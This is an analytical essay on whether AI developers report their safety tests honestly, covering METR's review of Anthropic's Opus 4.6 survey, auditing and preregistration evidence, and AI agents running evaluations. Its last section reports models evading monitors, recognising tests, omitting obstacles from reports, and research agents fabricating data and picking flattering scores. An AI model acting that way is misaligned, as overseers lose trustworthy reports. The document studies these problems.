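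Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is its name for its next level of safety precautions. Staff read in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" that level. The most important question was in a table labelled as covering abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". That label is the most leading of the three because staff could see from it what the company expected. The opening line is more even-handed, and METR accepts that stating a survey's purpose isn't improper. Staff may also answer more carefully if they know that a survey matters. Anthropic could measure the effect of the wording by giving a neutral version to half the staff it surveys.

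METR also doubts that staff can judge AI's effect on their work, because experienced programmers in its 2025 randomised trial believed AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. This is a good reason to give the survey less weight, but not much of a reason to think Opus 4.6 was more capable than Anthropic's staff said, since the same mistake would have led them to overrate it. METR has better grounds for doubting that people who have hardly used a model can predict what it could do with better scaffolding. METR asked Anthropic to report what access participants had and for how long. The Risk Report mentions only that some of the use involved versions other than the final one.

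The small sample would limit what the survey could show even if everyone had answered accurately. If Anthropic had chosen 16 people at random and none had said yes, up to 17% of its technical staff could still hold the opposite view, at the 95% confidence level. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it wouldn't correct the bias from a leading question or a one-sided follow-up.

METR had two further objections to the argument Anthropic built on the survey. Anthropic treats AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields, and METR thinks this is probably right but wants to see a case for it. METR also objects that ruling out full automation of AI research isn't enough to show the risk is low. Progress could accelerate enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. The survey contained some evidence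 about acceleration. The median participant thought Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, though METR's trial suggests such estimates can be too high.

### Why METR still agreed with Anthropic

Despite these problems, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR relied heavily on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared an analysis of how its staff used the model, along with examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this useful but still needed the other evidence. METR wrote in its summary of the review that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only the published report.

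So METR agreed with Anthropic's judgment but considered the evidence Anthropic gave for it inadequate. When Anthropic decided to release the model in February, it couldn't have drawn on months of public experience. Its judgment was probably right, but the same method could give the wrong answer for a more capable model.

Anthropic was also more open about the survey than most developers would have been. It published the first answers and described the follow-up without any outsider asking. In the system card, it said its case for ruling out the threshold was more tenuous than for any earlier model. It also told METR that one person hadn't directly answered, which METR had no other obvious way to discover. A company that wanted to hide the problem would probably have kept quiet, so motivated reasoning or an honest error is more likely than a deliberate falsehood.

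Anthropic also had little formal reason to want a survey result of zero, because crossing the threshold would have changed few of its precautions. A model past the threshold would have needed a certain level of security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the risk from misaligned goals was acceptable. Anthropic had already promised to write such a case for any frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one within days of the launch. It may still have wanted to avoid announcing that its model could replace its own researchers.

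### The missing correction and the later models

METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review on April 27. The original covers the Risk Report as published. In the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would explain the missing answer and restore the word "modest", so it dropped both complaints and found no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR was still expecting these changes when it published both versions in May.

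Anthropic doesn't seem to have made these changes. Its published report still has the sentence about "none of the participants", and the description of the survey still lacks the word "modest". The updated review therefore credits Anthropic with a correction that readers can't find. METR discloses the assumption and recommends the original review, but it would have been safer to publish the updated one after Anthropic changed the report.

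In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, according to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. Two of the 16 had initially said this about Opus 4.6. Oddly, the better model got fewer such answers. Some people may have misunderstood the earlier survey, as Anthropic said, or staff may have since learned how the company defines a replacement. With such small numbers, the difference could also be chance. This time, Anthropic included the dissenting answer in the published result.

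Anthropic also changed the threshold. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, a model now reaches it by replacing the entire research staff at a competitive cost, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The acceleration criterion covers a danger that METR thought Anthropic's argument had missed. But replacing the entire research staff is much harder than replacing one junior researcher, so a model could pass the old threshold without reaching the new one.

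When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May, it argued that the risk remained low because the model was no more capable than Mythos Preview. This argument saves a lot of work and is reasonable if the judgment about Mythos Preview was sound, but any mistake in that judgment carries over to Opus 4.8.

By August, Anthropic had a new test called CoBench, which asks a model to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). An internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so 62.8% understates the share of all such problems that Model 2 could diagnose.

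CoBench improves on the survey because each problem has a known answer and readers can compare the score with a stated mark. The mark would be more convincing if Anthropic had chosen it before seeing any scores. Finding the cause of a known fault is only part of a researcher's job, so Anthropic still needs people's judgment. According to Mowshowitz, a substantial number of its engineers now say that AI could replace junior staff within months.

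Anthropic concluded in August that its models couldn't yet replace its research staff, though Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw signs of acceleration in automated research. Anthropic's later card for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk from automated AI research as "low", up from "very low" in the February report.

### METR's other reviews of Anthropic

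METR had reviewed two earlier reports by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models and agreed with the main conclusion both times. In a 2025 review of a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR found the evidence clear and reasonably complete but thought some of Anthropic's conclusions might be overconfident. Both organisations revised their documents several times during that review.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, was more critical of the reasoning. METR found the evidence generally clear but several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly doubted whether Anthropic's tests would detect misaligned behaviour, since a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already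 used the model for weeks without a major incident.

In both of its 2026 reviews of Opus 4.6, METR relied partly on what happened after the release. This evidence is more persuasive for automated research than for sabotage. If Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field, someone would probably have noticed or wanted to boast about it, but users might have nothing to report if a model quietly undermined their work.

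METR may have agreed all three times because the risk really was low, but a reviewer who always agreed with the company would have the same record. The three agreements therefore don't show whether METR is too lenient. Its criticisms are better evidence of its independence, because a reviewer anxious to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call the company's evidence inadequate. A harder test will come when METR thinks a developer's main conclusion is wrong and the developer can still stop METR from saying so.

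### Who can stop the reviewer from publishing

Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR submitted its May review to Anthropic, mainly so that the company could remove sensitive information, but Anthropic could also veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing and did not use the veto. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

An unused veto can still affect a review, because the reviewers know about it while they write. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April. These exchanges help correct factual mistakes, but they also let both sides settle on wording the company will accept. The published reviews don't show how the draft changed.

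However, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, people could have asked why, so a veto would have somewhat damaged Anthropic's reputation.

METR worked under different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assesses AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which private information could be made public, and then wrote the joint report.

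| Term | May 2026 review of Anthropic | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Could a company block publication? | Yes, with a veto | No, but it could leave before approving the use of its private information |
| Would the public notice? | Probably, since METR could announce the review | Not necessarily, since a company could leave silently |
| Redactions | METR could disclose them, and there were none | METR disclosed only those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
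| Draft | Sent for comment and publication review | Sent a week before publication as a notice, which led to minor edits |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the loss of the company's approval right as a meaningful improvement, and it is. But a silent exit can distort the results more than a visible veto. Suppose ten companies join a review and three have serious problems. If two of those three leave silently, the published report will cover eight companies, only one of which has serious problems, so the share will appear to be 13% instead of 30%. Readers can't infer anything from a company's absence if they don't know which companies started, just as they can't infer anything from a missing test result if they don't know whether the developer ran the test. There is no evidence that any company left this review because of what METR found, but the terms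 would have allowed it.

METR may have had to let companies withdraw quietly to get four rivals to take part. A review with that option is more useful than one with no participants, and METR acknowledges that it didn't design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account.

METR also had discretion over which redactions to note. Companies could remove or anonymise their private information, and METR noted this only when it judged that the missing information mattered greatly to its conclusions. It acknowledges that companies removed a number of interesting supporting details without a note. Anthropic's earlier arrangements gave readers more help in assessing redactions. For the 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted text, and METR publicly judged the redactions justified on balance. For its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic again promised to ask reviewers whether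 the redactions were appropriate.

METR also says that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the terms it offered and some of its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies. In some cases, it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

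Any careful author would cut a claim that is both weak and irrelevant. But METR doesn't mention cutting weak claims that flattered a company. If it was slower to cut those, it made the same kind of mistake as Anthropic did with the survey, by checking unwelcome statements more strictly than welcome ones. METR could guard against this by having someone apply the same standard of evidence to every claim without knowing which company it concerns.

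A commenter on METR's post argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This is probably true while reviews are voluntary, because a company that dislikes one review can refuse the next, and METR would lose access it can't get elsewhere. Experiments in other industries have measured how much this kind of dependence changes what auditors report.

### What inside access still misses

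Inside access let METR find the missing answer, the leading label and the dropped word, which an outsider could not have found by reading the system card or rerunning a test. It also gave METR evidence in Anthropic's favour, such as the examples of the model's mistakes. But METR chose its questions after seeing a document that Anthropic had prepared, and it could do little to check some of the replies. After its 2025 review, METR said it had to assume many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

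The follow-up with the five employees is a good example. METR could have settled most of its doubts by reading the messages with the names removed, or by asking all 16 people itself. Asking them would have taken perhaps a day, and they could have answered without their employer knowing who said what.

A company also can't tell reviewers about problems it hasn't noticed. Mowshowitz points out that one of Anthropic's evaluations gave models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that the company discovered this only when it checked old runs after the incidents at OpenAI. Before then, a reviewer couldn't have found the problem by reading Anthropic's internal reports, and would have needed the raw logs and a reason to search them.

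A reviewer may also cover only part of a report. METR didn't review the sections on biological weapons, where Anthropic had changed an important limit. In one trial, experts used a model to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of 18. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. In the Opus 4.6 card, it lowered the limit to 1.8 after consulting experts on which mistakes would stop someone in practice. Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the change didn't affect its result. The next model, Mythos Preview, averaged 4.3, according to the notes in *Claude Mythos Preview*. That average would have triggered the old warning but not the new one. Anthropic disclosed the change and may have been right to make it, but an outside reviewer with access to the expert advice could have checked whether the reasons for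 it were good before it affected a result.

METR's review also came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. METR began reviewing the automated research section in March, a month after Anthropic released the model, and published its review in May. By then Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. METR's findings could still improve later surveys.

The delay's one advantage was that METR could take the public's experience with Opus 4.6 into account. It won't have that evidence for Model 2, because Anthropic has kept the model for internal use. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, which covers Model 2, but according to Mowshowitz it hadn't.

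## Experiments on procedures meant to make reporting more honest

Nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment on how AI developers report their own tests. Researchers in other fields have studied procedures that developers could copy, such as publishing a plan before the results or letting someone other than the company choose its auditor. The strongest evidence comes from a randomized experiment on factory pollution in India. The studies from medicine, psychology and economics compare people who used a procedure with people who didn't, or trials from before and after a change, so other differences may explain part of their results.

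### Naming the main measure in advance

Pre-registration means writing down the tests, the analysis and the decision rule before seeing any result. A large trial of a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and artery width. If the researchers can choose the main measure afterwards, they can pick whichever one shows a benefit. Researchers who register a trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, an American public registry, have to name the main measure.

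*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials that a US government institute funded to test drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Researchers had registered in advance all 25 trials published from 2000 onwards, but none of the 30 published earlier. Of the earlier trials, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main measure, compared with 2 (8%) of the later ones.

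Although these were randomised trials, nobody randomly assigned which of them had to register, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. They could rule out some other explanations, such as a change in how many trials compared the drug with a placebo, since that share was about the same in both periods. They couldn't rule out that ordinary heart care had improved so much that new drugs had less to add. The timing also raises doubt about registration as the cause. By their list, 18 of the 25 later trials had received funding before 2000, the year the registry opened, so researchers must have registered those trials partway through.

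Among the trials on their list that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, the share showing a benefit also fell, from 7 of 14 early trials to 1 of 21 later ones. So the fall isn't explained by the many early trials that measured things like blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to change than the number of deaths.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. This is the best evidence that registration mattered, because researchers who didn't have to name a main measure in advance might have been able to report almost half of these trials as successes.

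If an AI developer runs four biology tests without first saying which of them will decide whether the model is dangerous, it can base its conclusion on the most reassuring one and describe the other three as saturated or unrealistic.

### Registered reports and empty registrations

Some journals go further and publish registered reports. As *Practical routes to preregistration* describes, the journal sends the researchers' plan to reviewers before anyone collects data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. This removes much of the reward for a positive result and some of the opportunity to produce one. *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

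Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is hard to believe even without the comparison. As Scheel notes in *Positive result rates in psychology*, studies in the field are known for low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 80% power would support only 80% of them. But the gap between 96% and 44% probably overstates the effect of registered reports, because researchers choose whether to use the format. Many registered reports repeat earlier experiments, and researchers may be more likely to repeat an experiment if they doubt its result.

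Research on psychic powers offers a useful check, because most scientists are confident that such powers don't exist. *Registered reports*, a study of early papers on extrasensory perception and psychokinesis, compared 25 registered reports with 35 ordinary papers. In the ordinary papers, 28.4% of the statistical tests were significant, against 8.4% in the registered reports. If psychic powers don't exist, about 5% should be significant by chance, and the rate in the registered reports is within the margin of error of that figure. Researchers still chose the format themselves, but it is difficult to argue that the ordinary papers had more significant results because they studied more real effects.

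Pre-registration without this kind of review has a weaker record. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,992 test results from 314 papers on randomised trials in leading economics journals. Brodeur and colleagues looked for p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result becomes significant. One sign is an unusual number of results that only just pass the significance threshold. The 83 pre-registered trials showed no less p-hacking than the rest. But economists can register a trial with very little detail, and the 44 trials that also had a detailed analysis plan showed signs of less p-hacking, at least around the usual 5% threshold.

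This comparison isn't randomised either, so economists who volunteer a detailed plan may be more careful to begin with. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory, since researchers could then write plans just to satisfy the rule.

Many promises in AI developers' safety policies resemble the registrations without a plan. "We will test the model for dangerous hacking ability before release" commits a company to very little. A detailed plan might state that staff will run a named test ten times on the final version of the model, allow 20 hours per attempt, exclude only runs in which the server crashed, and treat an average of 50% or more as crossing the threshold. It would also specify what the company will do if the model crosses the threshold. Nobody could then drop the four high runs in the earlier hacking example without visibly breaking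 the plan.

Even with a detailed plan, a developer's staff would have more reason to want a particular result than researchers do when a journal has promised to publish whatever they find. Nobody can sensibly promise a developer that it may release a model regardless of the test results, so someone would need to check that the staff had followed the plan.

### The auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution. An auditor with a reputation for leniency can therefore expect more business. The rules included safeguards, such as allowing auditors who filed false reports to be stripped of their licence. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while measuring the pollution properly would have cost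 many of them around 40,000, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system for two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
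| Payment per audit | The factory paid, at a price it negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checks | The regulator did little checking | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the fund paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 |

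Because auditors were assigned at random, a factory couldn't choose a lenient one. The fixed fee covered the cost of real measurements and didn't depend on what the auditor found. The repeat visits, usually within a couple of weeks, made it risky to report a false reading, and in the second year auditors also lost money if their readings were inaccurate.

To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some ordinary factories, without telling the auditors or passing the results to the regulator. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust. In the repeat readings, 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They placed many of these just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than suspiciously low ones.

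The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to around 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at factories under the reform than at the others. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution was also lower at the reformed factories than at the comparison factories, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because of cleaner water. A few extremely dirty comparison factories account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped. The dirtiest factories improved most, while the share within the legal limit barely changed, probably because the regulator mainly punished extreme violations. It often threatened to close factories at more than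 ten times the limit or had their electricity cut off, but rarely did this to those just above the limit.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed factories when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this evidence isn't randomised. Some of the changes would probably fail alone. An auditor who received a higher fee with no checks could keep the money and continue to report falsely. And if factories still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would attract clients even with occasional checks. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the repeat visits began to collude with the auditors.

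The finding most relevant to AI is that the same firms reported differently depending on who chose, paid and checked them. METR needs developers' consent to get access, so its independence depends partly on its own integrity. A central fund that assigned and paid evaluators would remove some of the pressure to please developers. Rechecking should also be easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can store an exact copy of the model it tested, whereas pollution changes from day to day.

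AI is a harder case than pollution in two other ways. First, two people with the same equipment should get similar pollution readings, but two teams can get very different danger scores from the same model because one is better at eliciting its capabilities. Second, more honest reports led to less pollution because factories feared a regulator that had cut off utilities at about 10% of them in the year before the study. Regulators have no comparable record with AI developers, so more honest system cards might change developers' behaviour less.

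### Hiding the result while fixing the method

Physicists have another way to stop people from checking unwelcome results harder than welcome ones, which Robert MacCoun and Saul Perlmutter described in *Blind analysis* (*Nature*, 2015). Physicists had noticed that new measurements of physical constants were suspiciously close to published values. Researchers who got an unexpected number looked for mistakes until it changed, while those who got the expected number stopped looking.

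In a blind analysis, software changes the data before the team sees them, for example by adding a secret number to every measurement. The team can still find bugs, discard faulty data and choose a statistical method, but it can't tell whether these decisions move the answer toward the one it hopes for. Once the team agrees the analysis is finished, it freezes the method, removes the secret number and publishes what it finds. Particle physicists and cosmologists use the technique widely, though the case for it rests on this reasoning and on their experience. No one seems to have tested it by randomly assigning physics teams to work blind or not.

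An AI developer could do the same with a danger test. In the earlier hacking example, six runs averaged 46%, four averaged 58% and the threshold was 50%. If the software secretly subtracted 9 points from every score, staff would see averages of 37% and 49% and couldn't tell which side of the threshold the model was on. But they could still see which runs scored highest, so a team hoping for a low score could search those runs for faults. Giving each run its own secret number would make the highest-scoring runs much harder to identify.

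Blinding is harder when staff have to read what the model did, because anyone who reads the record of a hacking attempt will see whether it succeeded. The developer could hide the last steps of each record from whoever decides whether the run was valid, or use a script written in advance to exclude runs that crashed or timed out. Neither method catches every fault. For example, the record may show only at the end that the model found the answer key.

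Blinding would also suit staff surveys. When Anthropic followed up with the five employees who gave alarming answers about Claude Opus 4.6, it could have removed the answer to the main question from all 16 questionnaires and had someone check the rest for contradictions. That person would then have identified confused respondents regardless of how they had answered the main question.

### What AI developers have adopted

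| Procedure | Closest practice at AI developers | Evidence of its effect on their reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule set in advance | Anthropic set score limits for AI research ability in advance. OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment". | None measured. Anthropic turned mainly to staff judgment when a model roughly reached the limits. |
| Log of every run | OpenAI recommends tamper-proof records of what AI agents do. This isn't a public count of test runs. | None measured |
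| Held-out tests run by a separate team | Google DeepMind uses them for some safety tests. | None published |
| Blind analysis | No developer is publicly known to use it for danger tests. | None measured |
| Evaluators whom the developer doesn't pay | Government institutes test some models, with the developer's cooperation. | None measured |
| Random re-testing by outsiders | No developer is publicly known to accept it. | None measured |

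None of the three 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues graded stated what would have changed the company's conclusion, or whether the company had decided this before testing. A company may have had an unpublished plan, but readers can't tell whether staff followed it.

Google DeepMind has described its held-out tests since its first Gemini report in 2023. A group outside the model's development team runs what the company calls assurance evaluations. This group keeps the test prompts from the developers and passes on only high-level findings, which should make the scores more accurate. This does less to make the published report complete, because both groups work for Google, which still decides what to publish. Google doesn't appear to have published how much worse its models do on the hidden prompts than on similar ones the developers could see, which would measure the benefit.

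A developer could pre-register its test plan without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document. It may want to keep the plan secret so that rivals don't learn which tests it will run, or attackers what its biology tests cover. Nobody can reconstruct the plan from the code, but changing a single word of the plan would change the code. When the developer later shows the plan to the public or to a trusted reviewer, anyone who sees it can compute the code again to confirm that the plan hasn't changed. The developer would have to be limited to one code for each model, since otherwise it could publish codes for ten plans and reveal only the plan that suited the results.

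A complete log of runs is easy to keep, because the evaluation harness already records each run. It is harder to stop staff from running unofficial tests outside the harness. If they try a hacking test on a spare machine, see a high score and then adjust the official set-up, the log will still look complete. An outside body could hold the questions for the most important tests and release them only through software that counts each use.

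Models also change during testing, unlike drugs in a medical trial. A plan written when training begins may name tests that are too easy by the end. If a developer instead writes the plan just before the final round of tests, its staff will already have seen scores from earlier checkpoints and will have a good idea which tests the model passes. A reasonable compromise is to fix the decision rule early and let the developer change the tests until the final round, with a dated reason for each change.

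### Problems that no plan foresaw

Fixed rules can miss a danger that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did well on the planned tests, so a rule to release any model that passed them would have led to the same mistaken release. Such a rule might also have made it easier to dismiss the testers who were uneasy.

A preregistered plan can still leave room for unplanned work. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, researchers who write a registered report can add exploratory analyses after they see the data and can ask the editor to approve minor changes to the plan. A developer could likewise let testers explore freely and report those findings separately. Readers would then know which results came from a test chosen in advance and which came from a search that might have turned up something by chance.

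There is also some evidence that fixed plans don't make research less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics in psychology and neuroscience. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity. These ratings are opinions about published papers, so we can learn little from them about whether a team under a fixed plan would notice a strange new behaviour in a model.

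A developer also needs a rule for how to treat unplanned evidence. It makes sense to let a tester's unexpected worry delay a release, but to require approval from someone outside the launch team before an unexpected argument can override an alarm from a planned test. This rule is deliberately one-sided and will cause some needless delays. Those delays seem acceptable when the test concerns a dangerous ability, because a company can reverse a delay much more easily than a disaster. That reason doesn't apply to a coding benchmark, so the same standard should apply there in both directions.

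### A trial that developers could run

Each company runs dozens of tests on every major model, so a trial could randomly assign a new procedure to some tests and not others. Researchers couldn't learn much from randomising whole companies, because only about a dozen are at the frontier.

Before the final round of testing, the developer would give an outside body a copy of the model and a list of the automated tests it planned to run. The outside body would randomly split the list in half and tell the developer's staff which tests were in each half. It would rerun the tests in one half and publish its scores beside the developer's. It would also rerun the other half, but only for research, and would pool those scores across companies so that nobody could trace a discrepancy to a particular developer. Staff would therefore know which of their results the public could check, and nobody would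 have to deceive them.

The main outcome would be the gap between the developer's score and the outsider's, counted as positive when the developer's score was more flattering (higher on a useful ability, lower on a dangerous one). If the prospect of a public check makes reporting more honest, the gap should be smaller in the half with published reruns. An outsider may be better or worse than the developer at bringing out a model's abilities, but this should affect both halves equally because they are chosen by lottery.

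Researchers would have to count every test on the original list, including any that the developer later left out of the system card. Otherwise a developer could improve its record by omitting the worst results. Researchers could also ask readers to judge whether the outsider's score supported the developer's description of each result, without telling them which half the test was in.

The trial would need a few hundred tests. Suppose the gaps between the two scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, which allows for random variation in both scores and some differences in set-up.

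| Reduction in the average gap | Tests needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 4.6 points (as if staff stopped publishing the best of ten independent runs) | about 54 |
| 2 points | about 280 |
| 1 point | about 1,130 |

These figures use the usual 5% significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials of AI's effect on people's performance, recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new claims, which would raise the middle figure to about 480. Four developers that each tested three models a year with 25 automated tests would supply 300 tests a year, so the trial could detect a 2-point effect in about a year at the usual threshold, or in under two years at the stricter one. Some of the same chance factors affect all tests on the same model, so the number of tests needed might be somewhat higher.

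The same guidelines recommend using one version of the model for the whole study, so here the outsider must test the exact copy the developer tested. They also warn about spillover, where a treatment affects people who weren't supposed to receive it. A team that expects public checks on half its tests may become more careful with all of them, which would improve honesty but make the effect of the checks look smaller than it is. The effect may still be visible, since the auditors in Gujarat who worked under both systems behaved differently in each. Researchers could reduce spillover by randomising whole testing teams, but that would leave far fewer units to compare.

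The trial should leave out tests that need human participants, because they are expensive to repeat. A government institute with the right clearances could rerun the tests on biological weapons and publish only the differences between its results and the developer's. A central fund should pay for all of this, as in Gujarat, so that no evaluator depends on money from a developer it has embarrassed.

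Developers would still have to agree to take part, and the volunteers would probably be those with the least to hide. A trial among them might find no effect because their reporting was already honest, and we would learn little about the others. If the independent auditors that Illinois will require from 2027 get access to the models, they could choose at random which results to rerun, and the trial would no longer depend on volunteers.

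## When AI agents run the tests and write up the results

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading developers and do a growing share of the testing. An agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task, can run an evaluation, decide which runs were faulty and draft the summary. A report may therefore be too flattering before anyone on staff reads it.

### Claude's part in testing Claude

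When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, staff under time pressure used the model itself to debug the evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic volunteered this in the system card and warned that a misaligned model could influence the software meant to measure it. Anthropic thought the risk with Opus 4.6 wasn't significant, because its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals and it had found no evidence of any. That lack of evidence is less reassuring if the model helped debug the tests for such goals. The card also reports that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors.

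Results can also go wrong without sabotage. Anthropic warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Staff are most likely to ask for a fix when a score surprises them. If they ask an agent only to explain why a danger score looks too high, it will probably find an explanation. This is asymmetric follow-up again, but an agent can do far more of it than a person can in the same time.

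*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's system card for two models released in November 2026. According to the card, the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their task reports. Suppose a developer asks such a model to run a test of hacking ability, and a third of the attempts fail because of a broken tool. If the model doesn't mention the tool, staff will read the low score as evidence of safety.

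OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly over a similar fault. The new fault may have been milder, so releasing GPT-6.2 wasn't necessarily inconsistent with that decision. But OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so it may report less honestly in ordinary work than its test results suggest.

### Do research agents pick flattering results?

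*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that can plan experiments, run them and write papers without human help. The researchers invented a puzzle in which a program has to work out a hidden rule about strings of coloured shapes. Because the puzzle was new, the systems couldn't have seen the answers in training.

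In one experiment, the systems had to choose four benchmarks from a list of 20, which ranged from easy to extremely hard and had random names. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each benchmark, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of its runs. This was careless, but it didn't inflate the results, because the researchers shuffled the list each time.

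In another experiment, Luo and colleagues offered the agents two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that one came out lower. When the researchers listed a particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower one. With the order reversed, it reported both measures in 17 runs and only the higher one in the other three. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in just over half its runs and otherwise mostly substituted its own measures. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, which seems right, though the three runs that reported only the higher measure would be worth following up with a larger sample.

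To check for cheating, the researchers labeled 20% or 30% of the test questions with wrong answers, so a program that didn't cheat could hardly score above 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test answers, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had often replaced the data with a small sample or made-up data, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

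Luo and colleagues found the strongest bias in how the systems choose among finished experiments. Each system tries several versions of a project and uses an AI judge to pick the most promising. A careful researcher would choose using the training and validation data, and look at the test score only once, at the end. The researchers showed the judges sets of five versions, ranked by their training and validation results. In half the trials, they reversed the test scores so that the top-ranked version had the worst one.

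| Version the judge chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both judges followed the test scores, so these systems have best-of-N selection built in. A team that uses one will tend to publish inflated scores without anyone deciding to. The models in the experiment are now old, but a better model wouldn't necessarily remove the bias, because the software would still show the judge scores it shouldn't see. Hiding those scores from the judge would be an easy fix.

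### Papers that don't match the work

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave newer agents a harder test. Scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, and nine agents attempted each follow-up with no time limit. The instructions stated all the rules in advance, including that every number in an agent's paper had to match a log.

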